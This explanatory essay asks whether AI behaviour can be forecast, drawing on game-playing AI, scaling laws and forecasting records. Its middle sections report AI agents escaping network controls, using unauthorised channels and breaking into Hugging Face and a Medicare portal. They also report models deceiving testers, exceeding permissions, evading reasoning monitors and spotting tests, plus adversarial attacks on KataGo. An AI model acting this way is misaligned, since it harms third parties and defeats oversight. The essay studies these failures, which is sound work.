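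If the gains are real, studying AlphaZero made the grandmasters better at predicting its moves in positions they had not seen. That would count against the view that people can't grasp the ideas of much stronger players. It would also show more than an ability to understand a discovery once someone explains it. But the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected ideas that a weaker player could pick up. Some of the ideas they discarded were probably already familiar to humans or applied to only one position, while others may have been too hard to teach.

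In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly fights in different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and has since stayed above its old level, close to that of a strong program. The rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't fully explain it. The professionals also made more errors as these fights accumulated, while the programs seemed to make few at any stage. People seem to have learned to reach the kinds of position that programs play, but not to handle them as well as the programs do.

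Someone who can't follow a superhuman program might ask another AI system to explain it. Press and Golubev tested eight language models on this, using positions in which Stockfish rated one move clearly above another. Each model had to name chess ideas that explained the difference, precisely enough to be tested on positions it had not seen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.1% when asked directly. One of its explanations was essentially that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the examples but irrelevant. Its score rose to 29.6%, the best of the eight, when it first built a collection of ideas tested on 200,000 other positions. Even that score measures only whether the ideas pick out good positions, not whether they match the engine's reasoning. A fluent AI interpreter could therefore make people wrongly believe they understand a stronger system.

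### Starting without a rook

Chess players have long used odds games, in which the stronger side starts without a piece, to make uneven matches fair. These games also measure how large an advantage a weaker player needs to offset a gap in skill. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is now the most active odds player and had played more than a million such games by December 2025.

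Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which 17 players, some of them masters, started a rook ahead of Leela. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played quickly on a home computer, often in several games at once. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of Leela's fast matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players. In the challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen for a knight, and the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games would win $300. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

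| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Speed | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Slow | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Fast | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Nakamura | Fast | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Fast | Won 14–2 |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | Fast | Lost 14–20 |

Extra time helps humans a great deal against a handicapped engine. With a rook missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in slow ones. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a slow game would be even against a human rated about 2400 at rook odds, or about 2600 at knight odds. In a slow match at knight odds in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading 4–3 with one game left, according to a post by Kaufman that Blass (2025) quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight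 Odds Classical match*.

These results support the view that outcomes can be predictable when moves are not, but the forecaster has to know more than who is smarter. A superintelligence with little money or hardware, facing people with plenty of both, would be like a chess program that starts without some of its pieces. Whether it won could depend on the size of its handicap and how much time people had to respond. Thousands of chess games have shown how much material a given advantage in skill can offset, but nobody has a comparable figure for intelligence and resources.

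Before they had data, people misjudged how much extra material a human would need to make up for an engine's greater skill. Nakamura expected the engine's missing rook to help him more than it did. According to the Jerusalem report, when the odds project began two years earlier, probably no one imagined that Leela would beat grandmasters by wide margins without a rook.

Odds games don't quite test general playing strength, which is part of the explanation. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes on his website that finding the best moves matters much less in them than creating and maintaining tension, because the side that starts without a piece needs its opponent to make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes a very large improvement at knight odds to a network specialised for that handicap. An outsider who knew only the ordinary program's strength would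 have missed this, so knowing how the developers had trained the system was an advantage.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs, and a novice could reasonably bet on it against any opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat it. Although this attacker loses to amateurs, it won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the best human level. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

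The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. A group in Go survives only while it has an empty point next to it, and KataGo misjudges the danger to groups of this shape. It typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

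A rating puts players in a single order, but here KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Ratings predict results only among opponents who play in roughly the ways that produced the ratings. The prediction that the stronger player will win can fail against an extremely unusual opponent, even though the rules and KataGo's goal haven't changed.

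The flaw has been difficult to repair. KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker was winning 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- **More training on known attacks.** A new attacker still won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched heavily.
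- **Nine rounds of attack and repair.** The final version beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as that version, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting.
- **A different kind of neural network.** It had the same weakness, which suggests that the problem comes from learning by self-play.

The KataGo result is evidence against the builders-only claim. Outsiders found a way to predict when KataGo would lose, which neither its developer nor the many professionals who used it had noticed. But they needed access to do it. Wang and colleagues could feed any position to KataGo's network, and they trained against a fixed copy that couldn't adapt between games. People facing a superintelligence might have no such copy to practise on, and might not get a second attempt if the first failed. The result gives some reason to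 think a superintelligence could have blind spots, but not that people would find them in time.

### A test outside games

Everyone watching AlphaGo knew the rules and knew it was trying to win, and it couldn't change the rules when it was in a bad position. Games therefore provide a good deal of evidence about predicting an agent whose goal is known, but none about working out an unknown goal. They are also a weak test of Vinge's unknowability claim, which concerns minds that surpass people at everything, including inventing new kinds of activity.

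A better test would give AI systems of increasing ability the same loosely defined project, such as cutting a simulated hospital's energy bill over a year. Before each run, forecasters would give probabilities for whether the bill will fall by a tenth, which methods the system will use, and what will happen to things the instructions leave out, such as ward temperatures. The list of methods would include "something else". Some forecasters would see only the instructions, while others would also see how developers had trained the system or get advice from a weaker AI system. Brier scores would show how accurately each group predicted each outcome, and how that accuracy changed as the systems improved.

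People can predict that a superhuman chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves, which is an example of Vingean uncertainty. Suppose a hospital asks a series of increasingly capable AI systems to cut its heating bill. If Vingean uncertainty carries over from chess, forecasts of the bill should improve as the systems become more capable, but forecasts of their methods should not. The most important forecasts would be about whether the wards stay warm enough for patients. If those got worse with each stronger system, people could correctly predict that a superintelligence would cut the bill and still have no idea whether it would leave patients dangerously cold.

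## How well developers have predicted their own models

Nobody has run the hospital test, but AI companies have made predictions about their own models and found out whether they were right. If building a system lets someone predict it, as the builders-only claim implies, these companies should know in advance what their models will be able to do and how they will behave. They have predicted some capabilities very accurately, but their predictions about behaviour have been worse.

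### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the resources used in training. One common form is

*L* = *c* + *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>

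where *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power. The developer estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from small training runs. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because even a perfect predictor couldn't be sure what people will write next.

Suppose three small models use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing power and reach losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If the pattern holds, another hundredfold increase will lower it by 0.2, to 1.9. The formula gives the same answer with *c* = 1.7, *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.15. The developer can work this out before spending anything on the large model.

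For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI forecast the final loss on a collection of its own code by fitting a curve to much smaller models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast was accurate, and the largest of those models had used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

It is hard to tell from a forecast of loss what a model will be able to do. In the example above, a fall from 2.1 to 1.9 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15% instead of 12%, which doesn't show whether it can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were mostly good,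 though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which would have best tested whether it could foresee new abilities.

The report also describes tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains one of them, Hindsight Neglect, in which the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. The model first sees solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then gets a case where a bad bet won or a good bet lost. For example, a man had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and he won. He was wrong to take the bet, because it loses $89 on average. But the rule "yes if he won" fits the solved examples as well as the correct rule does, and larger models had increasingly given the wrong answer.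 GPT-4 reversed this trend, so a forecaster who had simply extended it would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do even worse than earlier models.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022, a team led by Jason Wei, then at Google, collected cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability suddenly. They called an ability emergent if only larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply.

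Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its errors on different digits are independent, its score depends on its accuracy as follows:

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
|---|---|
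| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model might improve steadily at getting single digits of an answer right while its score for whole answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two measures. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only for giving the right option the highest probability.

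This makes sudden abilities more predictable, but only for a developer who measures the right thing beforehand. A developer who tracks accuracy on single digits can predict the jump, while one who tracks whole answers would have to run the weakest model in the table thousands of times to estimate a success rate of one in a thousand.

The jump is also real for anyone who cares whether the whole task succeeds. If a break-in has ten steps and fails if any step fails, the same steady improvement takes the break-in from nearly impossible to routine. A developer could foresee this by testing each step if she knew the steps, but a capable model might find a route she hadn't thought of.

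### Scores on particular tasks

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by predicting the results of models trained with ten times as much computing power as the models he had data for. His errors averaged 6 percentage points for a combined score over many tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Someone worried about a specific ability, such as designing a virus, would want a forecast for an individual task.

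Even multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the need to predict the probabilities a model will give to the wrong answers, as well as to the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will pick it if the other 70% is split evenly among three wrong answers, at about 23% each, but not if one wrong answer gets 40%.

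More recent work is fairly discouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable scaling law for most tasks, even when the training data and the text used to measure loss stayed the same. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and others stayed flat before jumping. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that choosing measures carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity. The 2025 paper relied on models from two earlier projects, which may share some bias, and it acknowledges that better methods could overcome the problem.

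One result does suggest that developers have an advantage. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model's loss corresponds closely to its abilities as long as the training data stays fixed, even if the network's size and design change. A developer knows whether the data has changed, while outsiders usually don't. But companies often change their data between models, and they add later stages of training that can alter the results again. A developer who has changed both can't assume the old relationship still holds.

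### The Hugging Face incident

Developers can know what a model is capable of without knowing how it will behave. They can also discover a behaviour they didn't predict, either in testing or after an incident. OpenAI learned about some of its models' most serious misbehaviour in 2026 after incidents had occurred.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents (programs that carry out a task step by step using software tools) on computers it meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls on internet access, communicated with one another through unauthorised channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

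Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using the unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people responding did not know how significant those observations were. They fixed the immediate problem and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed, or failed to act on, several warnings. Nobody at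 OpenAI had combined the observations into a forecast.

The agents' reasons were hard to guess even for someone who knew how OpenAI had built the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the required answer by cheating, but they had read in a public paper that the test would also check how they got it, so many kept trying to break into other systems to find a proper solution. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents gained nothing by continuing.

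An engineer who knew this would have expected the agents to stop once they had the answer. She would have needed to know what they believed about the test to predict what they did instead. If she was looking for those beliefs, she could in principle have found them in the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this type of behaviour with hindsight. It still suggests that the company could have detected the problem in time without being much better at predicting its models.

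The setting also made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during these tests, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A forecast based on ChatGPT conversations would therefore have been very misleading about the same model's behavior in the July tests. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It applied this evaluation to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September.

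### An intrusion discovered two months later

The July incident led OpenAI to review its agents' activity earlier in the year. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports one finding, that an agent researching public medical spending in June had gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

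According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays press reports and OpenAI's own account, the agent gained access on 18 June, and OpenAI didn't discover this until mid-August, about eight weeks later. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September. The government hadn't noticed the intrusion and said it would investigate why.

This is weak evidence about foresight in one respect, because people at OpenAI might have thought such an intrusion quite likely without knowing that it had happened. But a developer who doesn't know what its current models have done lacks the data it needs to predict the next ones.

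### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests worked better with GPT-6.1 Astra, finding problems before the model's planned release in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it was allowed to do without checking first. OpenAI shelved the release in late September.

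The company found these faults before the public could use the model, but only after training it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI still had to investigate the root cause of the faults. If its engineers could have predicted them from the training plan, they would presumably have changed the plan. Building GPT-6.1 Astra gave them the advantage of testing it before outsiders could, which is different from knowing in advance how it would behave.

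OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In published safety findings quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

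Those last findings matter more for the future than the scores. A test is useful because a model behaves in it much as it does elsewhere. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then, good results are weaker evidence of what it will do after release. Models will probably get better at recognising tests as they become more capable.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

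OpenAI has tried to make its tests look more like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The rate of misbehaviour in the simulation is their forecast of the rate after release.

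The team made forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series, and fixed those for the latest, GPT-5.4, before looking at the results. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common than in the previous model, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types where the team could compare the simulations with an older method that used deliberately difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the older method 54%.

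However, many types of misbehaviour hardly changed between models. Over all 20 types, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT environment. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

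They also tried starting from a public collection of chats instead of OpenAI's private records. The forecasts were worse but still informative. Outsiders could therefore use the method if the company let them run the unreleased model.

Even an accurate simulation can miss very rare behaviour. A test of 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of catching something that happens once in a million requests, but the same behaviour would occur about a thousand times in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates such risks without waiting for the behaviour to occur. For each test request, it estimates the probability of a harmful response, even if this is tiny. The probability of one exact response can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn.

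They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add requests. Suppose it is 10<sup>−8</sup> among 100 requests and 10<sup>−4</sup> among 1,000. Their method uses the statistics of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods, and assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Here the exponent halves, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup> among 10,000 requests and 10<sup>−1</sup> among 100,000. Jones and colleagues found that this method could predict several kinds of undesirable behaviour across up to a thousandfold increase in requests.

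The forecast is reliable only if the later requests are like the test requests. Adding more ordinary requests to the test would not have shown what happens when hundreds of agents with unsolvable tasks find a way to message each other.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine the activity inside a network for signs of what it might do. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, which was to please the automatic graders used in training, including by exploiting their mistakes. Four other teams then tried to discover the goal. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

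None of the four teams had built the model, so the experiment suggests that access to a system can matter more than having made it. But the researchers had deliberately given the model its goal, and the teams knew there was something to find. A goal that arose by accident might be much harder to recognise, especially if it involved concepts that people don't have.

### Models that predict themselves

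A model might predict its own behaviour better than any human could. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about what they would do in imaginary situations, such as whether they would choose a short-term or long-term benefit. They also trained a second model on the record of the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first.

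The first model usually predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. In one comparison, a model from Meta predicted its own behaviour correctly about half the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted the Meta model's behaviour correctly about a third of the time. This suggests that the Meta model was using some information about itself that wasn't in the record. Binder and colleagues found this advantage on simple questions but could not reproduce it on more complex tasks.

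Later tests gave mixed results. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word prediction. They found no sign that a model's answers about its own knowledge matched its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model's behaviour. Unlike Binder's team, they hadn't trained the models to predict themselves, so the two results may be compatible. Later that year, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The best models identified the concept about 20% of the time.

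People who asked a model what it would do would also have to trust its answers. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had already done, so they could not safely rely on a similar model's predictions of its own behavior.

### Far more capable systems

Developers have made their best forecasts by measuring the same quantity on a series of similar models. This gives some reason to expect that the builders of a superintelligence could predict its loss, and perhaps its average score on tests they already had, but much less reason to think they could predict what it would do with an ability that none of its predecessors had.

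How many generations ahead a forecast reaches also matters. Williams and colleagues predicted the behaviour of one model from conversations with the model before it. Suppose such forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two, and new generations arrive too quickly for anyone to correct the errors. If every error went in the same direction, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 1,000 after ten generations.

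OpenAI's failures in 2026 don't prove that developers can never foresee a system's behaviour, because the company's monitors weren't running on the tests that went wrong, and a developer who chose a more predictable design might do better. No one can calculate how often AI companies predict their models correctly, because they publish few of their forecasts, while a failure such as a break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet.

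OpenAI learned about the July incident afterwards, but Hugging Face could still repair its systems and OpenAI could still stop its agents. There was also still time to investigate after the Australian intrusion. A developer that discovered a superintelligence's intentions only after it had acted on them might no longer be able to stop it.

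## Whether insiders forecast AI better than outsiders

OpenAI didn't foresee what its agents would do in July 2026, but outsiders might have done no better. A fair comparison has to ask both groups the same questions and then check their answers. Insiders may have an advantage because they see unreleased models, and builders may have one because they understand how those models work. But anyone can extrapolate from published scores, and people may be too optimistic about a technology they work on.

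### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. They classed 62 of the 95 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, then compared the two groups. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Both groups also resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing.

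The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

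Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by the predictors' fields. Researchers working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. People who were neither AI researchers nor futurists gave that range in 13% of their predictions and put it more than 75 years away in half. The groups seemed to disagree, but they were tiny.

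Disagreement doesn't show who was right, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons to expect experts' dates to be too early: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

The 2012 paper also draws on earlier research, independent of the spreadsheet, which found that experts do best when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast next year's test scores get that feedback, but people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI don't, so old guesses about human-level AI are weak evidence of how well the test-score forecasters do.

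### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate in earlier competitions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

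| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups did badly. If these were scored as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score would be about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

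The experts were clearly closer, but in all four cases progress was faster than most people expected, so anyone optimistic about AI would have looked accurate. The climate questions are a useful check because progress there was slower than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were closer. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

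The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The AI experts may have known something useful, or their optimism may just have happened to be right. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

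Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule, which an outsider can apply to a published trend as easily as an insider can. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which favoured the rules. Still, Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* describes a similar pattern in older forecasts, where models did better than expert judgement.

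### A panel that includes AI company staff

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. These groups gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys. About 8% of comparisons between pairs of groups (32 of 408) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for a leading AI company, so the other 56 could have masked any difference between those 20 and the other groups.

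The panel has repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, about five years earlier than forecast.

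That miss is less dramatic than it looks. The problems change over time, and the institute accepts that scores on later sets may be lower. A reader also pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

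Another missed forecast shows how much access can matter. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of the longest horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

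METR had evaluated Mythos in March. Someone there who knew the result could have beaten most of the panel without any special insight into how AI develops. This kind of advantage disappears once the result is published, and it doesn't help anyone forecast models that haven't been trained yet.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison by putting the same questions to employees of AI companies, economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median AI company employee, like the median member of every other group, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US economic growth of 2.5%. Nobody can score those forecasts until 2030, and someone who knows what the next model can do may not know how it will affect economic growth.

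### A scenario by a former insider

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024, when he left to found the AI Futures Project. He and his colleagues there compared the story with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

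| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their less quantifiable predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on how they combined the results. Weighting the 15 individual predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. That reason is sensible, though they were grading their own forecast.

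The AI 2027 scenario was a decent forecast for 2025, but Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI may not explain why. He seems to have been good at forecasting AI as an outsider. In 2021, before OpenAI hired him, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors on AI 2027, is a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND.

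A larger group did about as well on several measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Like *AI 2027*, they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88% when the result was about 81%. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, forecasting 62% when the best model scored 82%.

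The survey respondents' worst forecast was for revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* forecast revenue much more accurately, although it came out some months later and the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure. Even from the right figure, the yearly doubling or tripling that many of them assumed would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion.

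Another former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that human-level AI would arrive by 2027. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), judged three of his eight main predictions to be on track, four undecided, and one clearly wrong. He had expected models that anyone can download to fade away. Working at OpenAI doesn't seem to have helped him predict what its competitors would release.

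### Plans and advertisements

AI companies' announcements of what they expect to build are partly plans. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, though he warned that the company might completely fail to do so. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the target. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

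OpenAI chose the target, defined it and measured the result. It could also move staff and computing power to the project if it fell behind, so its forecast might be right only because of that extra effort. Such a forecast is useful to people planning around OpenAI's work, but it doesn't show that the company is good at predicting other developers' progress. Altman also gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

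Planners can also be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala observed that managers often estimate the length of projects quite well when they aren't directly involved in them. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that his company would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. He had access to Meta's unreleased models and controlled its budget, but in July 2026 he said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

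Company forecasts are partly advertising too, since a claim that human-level AI is two years away may attract investors and engineers whether or not it is true. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but few people think it did. Zuckerberg's admission is easier to believe than most statements by chief executives because it made his industry's products sound less impressive.

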